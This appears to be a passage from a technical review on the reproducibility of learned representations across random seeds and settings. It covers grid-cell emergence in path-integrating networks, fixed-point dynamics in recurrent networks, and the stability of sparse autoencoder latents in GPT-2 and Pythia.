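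Another disagreement is about Gaussian targets, which are easier to justify biologically. A Gaussian has its highest power at k = 0, so in a very large space the theory predicts no lattice. But only certain waves fit into a small square arena. The longest of these run parallel to the walls and combine into a square lattice, so the theory predicts that Gaussian targets will produce square lattices there. Sorscher and colleagues released new code that produced them.

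Schaeffer and colleagues examined this code and found that it used a more complicated architecture with 50% dropout. Reducing the dropout removed the lattices but left navigation unaffected, and changing the learning rate or the optimiser could also remove them. Sorscher and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.01 for one square-lattice network, a hundred times the rate for their main network. Schaeffer and colleagues then returned to the simpler recurrent network and tried Gaussian widths from 5 to 50 cm in steps of 2.5 cm, with both ReLU and tanh units. Neither type of unit developed lattices beyond what filtered noise would produce. The theory can explain why a lattice from a Gaussian target is square, but not why the lattice needs heavy dropout.

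They also tested the prediction that nonnegative activations favour hexagons over squares by replacing tanh with ReLU. They used the difference of softmaxes and three seeds per activation function. Scores for hexagonal symmetry rose, but scores for square symmetry rose even more, and some units had clearly square maps. Hexagonal and square lattices appeared in the same networks, although the theory predicts that the hexagonal pattern should prevail. Short training cannot explain this, because these networks trained twenty times longer than those in the 2023 paper by Sorscher and colleagues.

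The two groups also disagree about the width of the target. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the reply reported that grids were robust to width but showed results only for 11 to 13 cm. They had varied the width from 8 to 20 cm in networks of 1,024 units and found that grids could disappear. Since the reply used 4,096 units, they repeated their sweep at that size and again found that grids were very sensitive to width. Both results could be right if grids survive near 12 cm and fade further away, but that would conflict with Schaeffer and colleagues' earlier statement that grids were already much rarer at 11 and 13 cm.

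This matters for the theory because a difference of softmaxes is balanced at every width. As the width increases from 8 to 20 cm, the predicted wavelength rises from about 0.5 to 1.3 metres, which always fits in the arena. Changing the width should therefore change the lattice's spacing without destroying it. The finite arena might explain some of the cases where the lattice disappears, since the waves that fit are not spread evenly around every ring. But real animals' grids look much the same in familiar rooms of different sizes, which is a problem for a theory that relies on room size.

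Sorscher and colleagues had already found an artefact of this kind. In some of their simulations, the lattice spacings seemed to form a series with ratios of about 1.4, close to the ratio between modules in animals. They traced this to the waves that fit into a square box, whose lowest frequencies are in the ratio 1 : √2 : 2, and concluded that this effect was unlikely to explain the modules in the brain.

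### What is agreed, and what "robust" means

Both groups accept that the shape of the target matters and that grid cells do not prove that a system path-integrates. Sorscher and colleagues cite a model that forms grid cells without path integration. They also state their main result more cautiously than their paper's highlights do, writing that networks that must efficiently produce narrow fields with inhibitory surrounds, using nonnegative activations, have "a tendency to develop hexagonal grid maps". The critics object that the highlights, summary and introduction emphasise path integration and omit the need for this special target. The paper's "In brief" text does describe such outputs as essential, but a reader of the highlights alone would miss this condition.

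Path integration may still contribute. Dorrell and Whittington discuss a model that finds the best nonnegative maps for difference-of-Gaussians place cells without path integration. Its units have hexagonal maps, but some lattices are rotated by 30° relative to others, whereas all cells in a real module share an orientation. The lattices line up only when the network must also path-integrate. So the place-cell target may produce the hexagons and path integration may align them, but a grid score for single units doesn't measure this alignment.

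The groups mean different things by "robust". Sorscher and colleagues keep the special target and the nonnegative activations fixed and vary the architecture. They found hexagonal maps in all three of the networks they rebuilt, which is evidence that the architecture does not cause them. Schaeffer and colleagues count the target among the choices that should vary, and they also expect the result to survive changes of seed and width. A feature can therefore meet the first standard without meeting the second. In Weisberg's terms, the theory is a conditional statement that grids appear if a network has this kind of target and these activations. Even if one accepts the target as part of the condition, the failures inside the workable range suggest that the condition is incomplete.

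Whether to accept it depends partly on what the output cells represent. In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) identify two requirements. The output cells as a group must represent all parts of the room in the same way, and each cell must have a carefully tuned centre and surround. In their rejoinder, the group call both biologically unlikely for place cells. Sorscher and colleagues had already written, in their 2023 paper (online in October 2022), that any stable spatial signals with the same correlations would work. If so, the output cells need not be place cells, but someone still has to find such signals in the brain.

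A referee of Dorrell and Whittington's review explains that a model can test whether a proposed function produces grid cells if the biological constraints are known, or help identify the constraints if the function is known. Critics object that researchers use these network models to do both at once. A researcher who adjusts the target until grids appear cannot then use the grids as independent evidence that the brain's function is path integration.

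### Grids from other constraints

Other researchers have tried to obtain the ring by constraining the network, without building the ring into a target. One constraint, *conformal isometry*, requires that when the animal moves a short distance, the network's activations change by a proportional amount, with the same proportion in every direction. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained networks with Gaussian targets and got lattices only when they added this requirement to the loss. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* applies a related constraint through a normalisation in the network.

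An earlier model shows how such a constraint can replace the special target. *On Path Integration of Grid Cells* (2020) uses a sharp Gaussian to describe the similarity of two positions, so the target contains a wide range of frequencies. The model divides its units into blocks, and a requirement of equal scaling in all directions confines each block to its own ring, so different blocks cover different parts of the range. In one version, 16 blocks of 12 units developed hexagonal maps. These maps have several spacings, which the difference-of-softmaxes networks usually lacked, but the programmer chooses the number of blocks and the units in each in advance. The model therefore assumes separate modules, although the hexagonal maps inside them are a result.

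*Actionable Neural Representations* (2022) assumes that the code must support path integration, so each movement must have a consistent effect on the activations wherever the animal starts. In this model, the number of neurons in a module limits how many frequencies the module can use. More frequencies allow sharper peaks, so the width of a cell's firing spots relative to their spacing should indicate how many neurons are in its module. This prediction goes beyond the hexagonal pattern that researchers already knew about.

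Schaeffer and colleagues, who criticized the difference-of-softmaxes models, suggest that grids may need nonnegative activity, a path-integrating code that works the same way everywhere, a very large coding capacity, resistance to errors, and information spread evenly across cells. Their rejoinder describes a later model in which they trained networks to path-integrate and to keep the codes for different positions well apart. These networks developed several grid modules without any supervised target. This result is compatible with the group's earlier argument that grids are not a natural result of path integration, because path integration alone doesn't require the codes to be well separated.

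The 2026 model by Wang and colleagues also has no position target, so the ring calculation for a fixed population of place cells doesn't apply directly. Place-like and grid-like units emerge together in its networks, but the place-like units are much more consistent across seeds. In ten networks that differed only in seed, the standard deviation was about 2% of the mean for place-like units and 64% for grid-like units.

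That difference affects how to interpret the model's sweep, which used one seed at each of 1,000 settings. If seeds cause as much variation at other settings, they alone would give the mean count of grid-like units at each noise level a standard error of about 1.9 units. It would then be hard to attribute a difference of six or more units between the means at two noise levels to seeds, but seeds could easily produce the same difference between two individual networks.

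## Recurrent networks: what recurs when single units do not

A grid score measures one unit at a time, so it can miss a computation that networks share but carry out with differently tuned units. Researchers who train recurrent networks on memory and decision tasks have therefore looked for similarities between networks at other levels, from the weights to the outputs.

### Five levels of description

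A standard test is the three-bit flip-flop task. The network has three inputs, which are usually 0 but occasionally jump briefly to +1 or −1. Each of its three outputs must hold the sign of the last pulse on the corresponding input, so the network must be able to store any of 2³ = 8 combinations of signs.

A single unit can remember one of these bits if its activation h follows the rule

hₜ = tanh(2hₜ₋₁ + 3xₜ)

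where x is the input and t counts time steps. Without input, the activation stays put at −0.957, 0 or 0.957. These values are fixed points, states that the update leaves unchanged. The outer two are stable: if the activation slips from 0.957 to 0.857, the next step brings it back to 0.937. The fixed point at 0 is unstable, because small displacements from it roughly double at each step. A +1 pulse takes the activation from −0.957 to 0.795, and it then settles at 0.957, so the unit has stored the new bit.

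Three such units, one per bit, have 27 fixed points. Eight are stable and form the corners of a cube. The other 19 lie at the midpoints of the cube's edges, the centres of its faces and the centre of the cube, and are unstable in one, two or three directions.

A researcher can compare two trained networks at several levels:

| Level | What the researcher compares | Changes that make no difference |
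|---|---|---|
| Weights | connections between units | renumbering the units |
| Unit tuning | what each unit responds to | also, producing the same responses with other connections |
| Geometry | how the activity patterns are arranged in activation space | also, rotating the whole arrangement |
| Dynamics | fixed points and the flow between them | also, bending or stretching the arrangement |
| Behaviour | outputs | anything inside the network that leaves the outputs alone |

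To see how unit tuning and geometry come apart, suppose a second network stores the same bits b₁, b₂ and b₃ (each +1 or −1) in mixed form:

unit 1 = (2b₁ + 2b₂ − b₃) / 3

unit 2 = (−b₁ + 2b₂ + 2b₃) / 3

unit 3 = (2b₁ − b₂ + 2b₃) / 3

If all eight memories are equally common, no unit in this network has a correlation above 0.67 with any unit in the first network, so a matching rule with a threshold of 0.7 would produce no matches. But the eight activity patterns still form a cube, only rotated, so the geometry matches perfectly.

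### Shared fixed points, different geometry

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained networks on the flip-flop task and two others. In one, the network received a number and had to produce a sine wave of the corresponding frequency. In the other, context-dependent integration, it received two noisy signals and a cue, and had to keep a running total of only the cued signal.

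The study tested every combination of four architectures (a simple recurrent network, UGRNN, GRU and LSTM), two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights, which gave 96 settings. For each setting, it tuned the learning rate and gradient clipping and then trained networks with 30 different seeds, for a total of 2,880 networks per task.

They compared the networks' geometry using singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). SVCCA first keeps the directions that carry most of the variance in each of two networks, typically about 95%. It then finds linear combinations of these directions that correlate as highly as possible between the two networks when both receive the same inputs. On this measure, the networks clustered by architecture and by activation function in all three tasks.

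The dynamics were much more alike. For the flip-flop task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found each network's fixed points by numerical search, started the network near each one 100 times, and recorded where it went. They drew the results as a graph, in which stable points lead only to themselves and unstable points lead to several stable ones. The graphs were very similar across architectures, with one stable point for each of the eight memories. In the sine-wave task, every architecture had one fixed point per frequency, surrounded by a slightly unstable oscillation at about that frequency.

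Agreement was weaker for context-dependent integration. All the architectures formed an approximate line of fixed points, along which a network can hold any running total. But the arrangement of points on the line was more similar among networks with the same activation function. The simple networks also stored the total along a single direction, while the gated ones spread it over many directions.

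The method for comparing graphs requires every network to have the same number of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded the flip-flop networks with an unusual number (fewer than 10%). Those networks are the most likely to use another mechanism, so excluding them makes the networks look somewhat more alike than they are. The researchers write of "hints of universality". A later survey, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), cites their paper for the claim that networks trained on the same task "converge to dynamically equivalent solutions", which is more than results from three tasks can support.

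In the integration task, the researchers also found that a trained and an untrained network could be more geometrically similar, as measured by SVCCA, than two trained networks with different activation functions. A high SVCCA score can therefore reflect a network's architecture rather than what it has learned.

### What makes solutions vary

Solution degeneracy means that networks perform a task equally well but differ internally. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), Huang, Singh and colleagues measured it in 3,400 networks on four tasks: the flip-flop, sine waves, path integration, and delayed discrimination, in which the network compares two pulses separated by a delay. They trained 50 networks for each condition and stopped training once the error fell below a fixed limit, so the networks in a comparison performed about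 equally well.

They measured variation at three levels:

- **Behaviour.** They doubled the length of the trial (or of the delay) and took the standard deviation of the networks' errors. Two networks that make different mistakes of the same size count as identical on this measure.
- **Dynamics.** For each network, they fitted a matrix that predicts the next activity pattern from recent ones. They then measured how far apart two networks' matrices remain after the best possible rotation or reflection, and averaged this over all pairs. Unlike the graph method, this works for networks with different numbers of fixed points.
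- **Weights.** They renumbered one network's units to bring its recurrent weights as close as possible to the other's, and measured the remaining difference.

The table shows how each factor changed the variation between networks:

| Factor increased | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | less | more | less |
| Feature learning | less | more | more |
| Network size | less | less | less |
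| Penalty favouring sparse or low-rank weights | less | less | less |

With more complex tasks or stronger feature learning, trained networks become more alike in their dynamics but less alike in their weights. Huang and colleagues made tasks more complex by adding channels, lengthening the delay or requiring a second output. Fewer kinds of dynamics can solve a harder task, so the networks' dynamics become more similar. Harder tasks also make the weights move further from their random starting values, and the final weights differ more between networks.

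Feature learning is the extent to which training changes a network's internal features from the random ones it started with. Huang and colleagues controlled it with a scaling parameter. When feature learning is weak, the weights barely move, but each network relies on its own random features, so the dynamics differ from seed to seed. When it is strong, the dynamics converge across seeds, but the weights spread further apart. Behaviour on longer trials also became more variable, possibly because these networks overfitted the trial length they were trained on. Networks with similar dynamics during training can therefore behave differently in new situations.

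The result for network size holds only when feature learning is kept constant. In ordinary training, wider networks tend to learn weaker features, which can make their dynamics more variable. The effect of size on weights is also less certain than it appears in the table. Huang and colleagues divided the weight distance by the number of weights when comparing sizes. With their scaling, quadrupling the number of units would at least halve this figure even between random, untrained networks, so some of the decrease may not come from training.

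They also measured the distance between two samples of activity from the same network. On average, it was about a tenth of the distance between networks, so different seeds lead to measurably different dynamics even when the networks share a broad strategy. Factors that made the dynamics more alike did not reliably make the geometry more alike, so the SVCCA results did not follow the pattern in the table.

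Most of these networks were simple RNNs with tanh units. As a check, Huang and colleagues varied the complexity of the sine-wave task in GRUs and saw the same pattern of opposite effects on dynamics and weights.

### Several mechanisms behind the same performance

Other studies have found networks that differ even in their dynamics. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) first trained 10,000 two-unit networks, from random starting weights, to move from the state (1, 0) to the state (0, 1) in ten units of time. Some networks had a stable fixed point near the target, some circled through the target on a repeating loop, and some passed through it and faded to zero. The loss measured only the state at time 10, so it did not distinguish between these solutions.

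They then trained 400 simple recurrent networks, with 20 to 50 units each, on each of three larger tasks. In interval reproduction, the network receives a "ready" pulse and, 20 to 50 steps later, a "set" pulse, and must then produce its own pulse after the same interval. In one network, activity followed the same path through activation space before and after the "set" pulse, which moved it back to an earlier point on the path. If "set" never came, the activity reached the end of the path and the network produced its output anyway. Another network used separate regions for the two waits, and its activity went round a loop until "set" arrived.

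Turner and colleagues reduced each network to a graph of the states it passes through and the inputs that move it between them. Four types of graph covered 93% of the 400 networks. The two most common types worked similarly on the trained intervals and differed only in what happened after the output pulse. Whether they count as two mechanisms depends on whether a mechanism includes the network's response to situations absent from training.

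The mix of types varied with architecture. The most common type among GRU networks never appeared in the 400 simple networks, though some other types appeared in every architecture.

A difference in tasks may explain why these results seem to contradict those of Maheswaranathan and colleagues. When Turner and colleagues tried context-dependent integration, they too found much less variety, and the differences between networks were of degree. They suggest that a task constrains a network more if it requires an informative output at every step, as the flip-flop does, than if it requires only one answer at the end. This fits the two-unit example, in which the loss depended only on the final state.

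### Solutions that ordinary training misses

Every seed could give the same solution because of the training method rather than the task. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, trained 40 networks per task, with ten seeds at each of four scales of starting weights. Ordinary training consistently gave the textbook solution on the flip-flop, context-dependent integration and angle-memory tasks.

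They then trained further networks with an added penalty, which was high if a linear combination of the new network's activity could reproduce the old network's activity. The penalty ignored the activity that drives the output, since that must match in any two networks that solve the task. The new networks stored their memories in oscillating activity instead of at stable fixed points. Their outputs were slightly but noticeably worse on the flip-flop task, but they did better than the ordinary networks in some hard conditions, such as remembering an angle for a long time with a lot of noise. They analysed only two alternative networks per task, so the study shows that other solutions exist but not how common they are.

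Another method starts from a trained network and changes it gradually. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, looked for small weight changes δ that hardly affect the output. Near the trained network, the squared change in output is approximately proportional to

δᵀHδ

where the matrix H describes how sensitive the output is to each combination of weights. Many combinations have almost no effect. The researchers took a small step along one of these, corrected any drift in the output with a few steps of ordinary training, and repeated the process, recalculating H when necessary.

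They started from flip-flop networks with eight stable fixed points and walked in random directions of this kind. The fixed points disappeared, and activity instead drifted within eight separate regions, one for each memory, mostly in directions that don't affect the output. When they steered the walk away from the original geometry or dynamics, the networks ended up further from the original than independently trained networks were, even though their weights had changed less. All the networks still solved the task with more than 99.9% accuracy, but one steered network recovered less well from disturbances to its activity, and another slowly lost its memory during long waits.

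The same method worked on a much larger image classifier. Changing its weights by 1.3% left its internal geometry less similar to the original model's than an untrained model's was. Its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, fell by less than one percentage point. The researchers conclude that separately trained models may agree because the optimiser samples only a narrow part of the available solutions.

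A mathematical analysis shows how the loss can select the solution. In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) studied a linear network that receives a number and must output it after a delay τ. They minimised

total activity + λ × (sum of squared weights)

on the condition that the network recalls the number correctly. When λ is large, the best network holds the number in one slowly fading pattern of activity. When λ is small, it passes the number along a chain of patterns and amplifies it just in time for the output, which keeps activity low during the delay but requires larger weights.

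Low activity also makes the network more sensitive to noise. If E is the total activity and Q measures how strongly noise in the units disturbs the output, then

E × Q ≥ τ²

so halving the activity doubles the lowest possible sensitivity to noise. In nonlinear networks that had to remember +1 or −1, a strong penalty on weights produced a stable fixed point for each value. When the researchers reduced λ below a critical value, so that activity mattered more, these fixed points disappeared.

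In their 2019 sweep, Maheswaranathan and colleagues varied the strength of a penalty on weights but never penalised activity. Gradient descent tends to favour small weights even without a penalty. If small weights favour fixed points, that influence was present in every run, so the sweep can't separate it from the demands of the task.

The learning rule can matter too. *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (2025) compares two ways of training networks on a context-dependent decision task, with correct answers and with rewards. Both kinds of network reached high accuracy, but the reward-trained networks more often settled into quasi-periodic activity, which oscillates without ever exactly repeating.

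### Choosing the level

The flip-flop results are compatible because they describe networks at different levels. Standard networks with the same architecture have similar geometry across seeds. Qian and Pehlevan could predict the activity of any of their standard networks almost perfectly from that of any other. Geometry differs across architectures, but most networks still share the same fixed points. Even the fixed points can disappear when researchers steer training or move through weight space, though the networks still have eight distinguishable states.

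Any network that solves the task must have those eight states, because it cannot produce eight different outputs from fewer than eight internal states. We would therefore learn little about the mechanism from finding them in every run. A comparison is informative only at a level of description where networks that solve the task could have differed.

Comparing single units has the opposite weakness. It can show a difference where a rotation would reveal a match, as with the rotated cube. A similar problem arises when SAEs find different directions within a shared subspace. But broader comparisons can hide real differences. Nayebi and colleagues fitted weighted sums to mouse recordings, and networks that lacked several grid modules still got excellent scores.

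Researchers can also study single units across runs without pairing them. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks of 100 units to switch between four rhythms, from slow (4–7 Hz) to fast (30–50 Hz). The networks could learn each unit's time constant, which sets how quickly its activation can change. No unit in one run had a fixed counterpart in another, but the quickest units consistently produced the fast rhythms. When the researchers stopped the quickest 10% of units from oscillating, the typical network lost the fastest rhythm completely. When they stopped the slowest 10% instead, that rhythm kept 96% of its power.

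Other aspects of the solution varied between runs. The two fastest rhythms used largely the same units in some networks but overlapped much less in others. The networks also changed rhythm in different ways, by activating other units, shifting the average activity of the whole network, or changing the units' relative timing so that some oscillations cancelled out.

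## Sparse autoencoders that differ only in their random seed

In the tests on recurrent networks, every run produced a new network. The simplest test of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) retrains only the SAE, using the same activations in the same order but different random starting weights. If the activations determine the features, both SAEs should learn the same dictionary, apart from the order of the latents.

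*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* warns that training SAEs on data in the same order probably makes their latents easier to match, which may inflate the measured agreement. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, made a small comparison using SAEs with 3,072 latents trained on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Pairs of SAEs shared about 46% of their latents whether or not the seed also changed the order of the training batches. But these SAEs went through the same 5 million activations about 16 times, so the order had less influence than it would in a single pass.

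### Nine seeds on Pythia 160M

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M, using 8 billion tokens from the model's own training data. Two SAEs shared 42% of their latents under a strict rule that requires the encoder and decoder matchings to agree with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The 30% they found for Llama 3 8B was for larger SAEs, with 131,000 latents.

A latent with no match in one SAE will probably have none in the next. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs, for a total of nine, and found that about 35% of latents existed in only one. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of turning up in each new SAE, only 0.58⁸, or about 1.3%, would be missing from all eight of the others.

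Training SAEs with more seeds might not produce a match for every latent. The share of latents found in only one SAE fell slowly as the number of SAEs grew, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that continues to zero. If 35% of the latents in each dictionary appear in no other SAE, the nine SAEs contain about 103,000 such latents, over three times the size of a single dictionary.

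Many of these latents have clear meanings. Paulo and Belrose had a language model explain each latent from 40 examples and then use the explanation to predict which of 200 new passages would activate it. The average score was 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and latents shared by more SAEs tended to score higher. But a sizeable fraction of the latents found in only one SAE also scored well. One of them responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a score of 0.865. Its nearest available partner in the other SAE, at a cosine similarity of 0.10, responded to characters embedded in longer words. A researcher who used only the second SAE would have had no sign that a latent for these citations was missing.

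The usual quality measures would not have revealed the problem either. Ghosh and colleagues found that an SAE trained on 5 million tokens scored nearly as well on several standard benchmarks as one trained on 500 million, although only 2% of its latents strictly matched.

### Why earlier studies found more agreement

Two earlier studies had suggested that the seed hardly matters. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same size and found that 94% of latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor et al., 2024) also found that ordinary SAEs trained on GPT-2 learned similar features from different seeds.

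Paulo and Belrose point to two differences. The earlier SAEs were smaller, and they were ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, whereas their own were TopK SAEs. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Braun and colleagues used a dictionary of 46,080 entries, about 26,000 of which were active in the SAE they examined most closely. That is not far below 32,768. The evidence for SAE type is stronger, because Paulo and Belrose also got more overlap on GPT-2 when they switched to an L1 penalty.

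Leask and colleagues also used a more lenient counting rule than Paulo and Belrose did. They compared only decoder directions and let several latents have the same counterpart.

Even with an L1 penalty, agreement between seeds depends on the rest of the loss. Braun and colleagues trained some SAEs only to preserve the language model's final predictions, not to reconstruct the layer's activations, and different seeds gave quite different features. When they also trained the SAEs to preserve the activations of later layers, the features agreed again. Evidently, many dictionaries can lead to the same predictions, and the extra requirement rules most of them out.

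### A reappearance probability for each of 16,384 latents

Nine SAEs are enough to show that some latents recur more than others, but they give only a rough estimate of how often a particular latent recurs. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 are active on any token. The SAEs take as input the model's residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. The researchers trained every SAE on the same billion tokens in the same order.

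The mean reappearance probability was about 0.75. This is also the average share of latents that have a match in another SAE, so it can be compared directly with the 42% for Pythia 160M. It is much higher, but Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, and their SAEs were half as wide and used a different model and a different kind of activation. The two experiments don't show how much each difference contributes.

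Latents varied widely around the mean. 52.2% were stable, reappearing in at least 91 of the 95 other SAEs, and 9.8% were unstable, reappearing in at most four. If every latent had a 0.75 probability of reappearing, nearly all of them would reappear in between 58 and 84. A separate comparison of layers in the same paper gives 44.7% stable and 8.0% unstable for what appears to be the same setting, so these shares could be off by several percentage points.

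That leaves about 38% of latents in neither group. For the overall mean to be 0.75, these must reappear about 60% of the time on average. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only the two extremes, so we learn little about the latents in between.

### How stable and unstable latents differ

The table compares the two groups. The last three rows cover only latents whose explanations scored above 0.7.

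| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the dictionary | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Share of tokens on which the average latent is active | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Explanations containing "substring" | 11.3% | 38.9% |
| Explanations containing "starting" | 5.2% | 27.6% |
| Explanations containing "phrase" | 32.0% | 4.1% |

Unstable latents are fewer than stable ones and activate less often. Multiplying each group's size by its average activation frequency gives about 38 stable latents and only about three unstable ones among the 64 active on a typical token. Stable latents also reach very high activations more often.

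The explanations of unstable latents mostly describe spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro" or contain "cran". Those of stable latents more often describe grammar or meaning, such as reflexive pronouns, words related to peace and calm, or phrases like "so as to" that state a purpose. Stable latents were also about 4.5 times as likely to have an explanation with a perfect score. Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-5 a hundred explanations labelled as stable or unstable, then asked it to sort a hundred new ones, half from each group. It sorted 88% of them correctly.

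Explanations predict stability much less reliably in the full dictionary, where the two groups differ in size. Among the latents with good explanations, 6,547 were stable and 1,020 were unstable. At the rates in the table, about 740 of the stable latents and 400 of the unstable ones have explanations that mention a substring, so a latent from either group with such an explanation is still more likely to be stable.

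How often a latent activates is also a weak guide to whether it will recur across seeds. In the nine SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, the most active latents had counterparts in every SAE and the least active had none, but Paulo and Belrose found no steady trend in between. Many unmatched latents were more active than the average latent with a match in every SAE. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* measures the relationship in SAEs trained on Pythia 70M, also with the same data order. Given one stable and one unstable latent, choosing the stable one by frequency alone would be correct about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using a combination of six statistics, including frequency, would raise this to about 87%.

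### Removing latents in groups

To find out how much each group matters, Gerasimov and colleagues masked latents by setting their values to zero before the decoder adds up the reconstruction. They measured the drop in explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. They also put the resulting reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured the next-token loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word piece that came next.

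For every N stable latents, the researchers masked 4N unstable ones to make the comparison fair, because unstable latents are active less often. They drew the latents at random ten times for each N and averaged the results. Masking also shortens the reconstructed vector, which could by itself affect the model's predictions, so they ran a second version in which they rescaled each masked reconstruction to its original length.

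Masking four times as many unstable latents as stable ones more than makes up for the unstable latents being active less often. On an average token, about 0.44 of 100 masked stable latents would have been active, compared with about 0.72 of 400 masked unstable ones. This surplus helps to compensate for the unstable latents' lower activations. The dictionary has only about 1,600 unstable latents, so the largest possible comparison is between masking all of them and masking about 400 stable ones, or 5% of the stable group.

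Masking even a large number of unstable latents changed the explained variance only slightly and the next-token loss modestly. Masking far fewer stable latents worsened both much more. On average, a stable latent contributes more to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than an unstable one, and the difference in frequency doesn't explain this.

### SAEs trained on a random GPT-2

Latents could be stable for reasons other than what GPT-2 has learned. All 96 SAEs had the same design and saw the same text in the same order, and any of these similarities might push them towards the same directions. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by repeating the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, keeping the architecture and SAE settings the same.

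With the random model, the stable fraction fell sharply and most latents were unstable. This held over a wide range of cosine thresholds, not just 0.7. The large stable group must therefore depend on GPT-2's trained weights, since the shared text, order and SAE design were not enough to produce it.

Many latents trained on the random model had high automatic explanation scores, as Heap and colleagues had found for the Pythia models, so the scores alone would not have shown that the model was random. But latents rarely recurred under other seeds. Recurrence is therefore better evidence than a good explanation that a latent reflects something the model learned.

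The control does not show that GPT-2 uses every stable latent, or that matched latents are interchangeable. Matching by decoder direction alone seems to have worked well in SAEs trained on Pythia 70M, where *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports a median correlation of 0.90 between the activations of stable latents and their matches. But Li found that in vision models, removing a latent and removing its match can have quite different effects.

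### Does unstable mean unimportant?

The masking results are averages over all tokens and over large random groups. A latent can matter a great deal in a few contexts without affecting such an average, so these results aren't enough reason to ignore unstable latents.

Suppose a latent is active on one token in 100,000, and removing it raises the loss on those tokens by 2, which makes the correct next token about seven times less likely. The average loss over all tokens rises by only 0.00002. If another latent is active on 0.44% of tokens and removing it raises the loss on each of them by 0.01, the average rises by 0.000044, more than twice as much, although the latent hardly matters on any token. The latent for Supreme Court citations might be of the first kind, as might a latent for some rare but dangerous behaviour, which a safety researcher would most want to find.

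One remedy is to measure a latent's effect only on the tokens where it is active, as *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* does for reconstruction error. Used alone, this measure would distinguish a stable latent from an unstable one about 80% of the time, compared with 61% for frequency. So stable and unstable latents differ in more than how often they are active. However, this result concerns reconstruction, not the model's predictions, and individual latents may not follow the average tendency.

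Gerasimov and colleagues built an SAE from directions that had recurred across seeds and trained it briefly. Some of its latents then moved to directions with lower reappearance probabilities, which suggests that these less stable directions helped with reconstruction.

The most direct challenge to the idea that important latents are more stable comes from Delisle and Tan, who removed each active latent in their GPT-2 SAEs one at a time and ranked the latents by the increase in next-token loss. Only 5.5% of the top 50 had a match in another SAE, compared with 46.6% of the whole dictionary.

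Delisle and Tan trace this to massive activations, extremely large values that many language models produce in a few units at particular tokens. In GPT-2, these cause 97% of the variance in the layer to lie along a single direction. A TopK SAE can rebuild that direction in many ways. Say it is the first of three axes, and the activation is (12, 0, 0). One SAE might write it as

10 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 10 × (0.6, −0.8, 0)

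and another as

10 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) + 10 × (0.6, 0, −0.8)

Both reconstructions are perfect, but each latent in the first SAE has a cosine of only 0.36 with each latent in the second, so none match. If we remove the second latent from the first SAE, the reconstruction becomes (6, 8, 0). The 8 on the second axis is an error that the missing latent had canceled. Delisle and Tan found that such errors account for most of the damage. In GPT-2, removing only the part of each top latent that lies outside the dominant direction still produced 97.5% of the total effect.

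These latents are important to the SAE that contains them, but their large effects don't show that GPT-2 has a corresponding feature. When Delisle and Tan excluded the 2.3% of latents that were noticeably aligned with the dominant direction, 77.5% of the new top 50 had a match in another SAE. This is well above the rate for the whole dictionary, so the most influential of the remaining latents do recur more often than average. The new top 50 also had much smaller effects, averaging 0.013 instead of 0.097.

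The result also depends on the model and the removal method. In two Gemma models, where the dominant direction accounts for less of the variance, 87% and 92% of the top 50 were shared without any exclusions. In GPT-2, the shared percentage rose from 5.5% to 83% when the researchers replaced each latent's nonzero values with other values typical of that latent rather than with zeros. In Pythia 1.4B, the same change raised it only to 27.5%.

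It is unclear how far this applies to the SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues, which were about five times wider and were trained on 200 times as many different tokens. Their masking test removed random groups of latents, so it could not show whether a few unstable ones had unusually large effects. But Delisle and Tan found that importance and reproducibility were only weakly related across all the latents in each of their models, not just those at the top of the ranking, with rank correlations of 0.11 to 0.19. Knowing that a latent is unstable therefore doesn't help much in predicting how much removing it would matter.

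## Sparse autoencoders across sparsity, width, architecture, data and training length

When an SAE's settings change, studies can measure both agreement and survival. Agreement is how well SAEs with the new setting match each other across seeds. Survival is whether latents found under the old setting still appear under the new one. High agreement doesn't guarantee survival, because two settings could each give very consistent dictionaries that have little in common. Most studies measure only agreement.

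### Sparsity and SAE type

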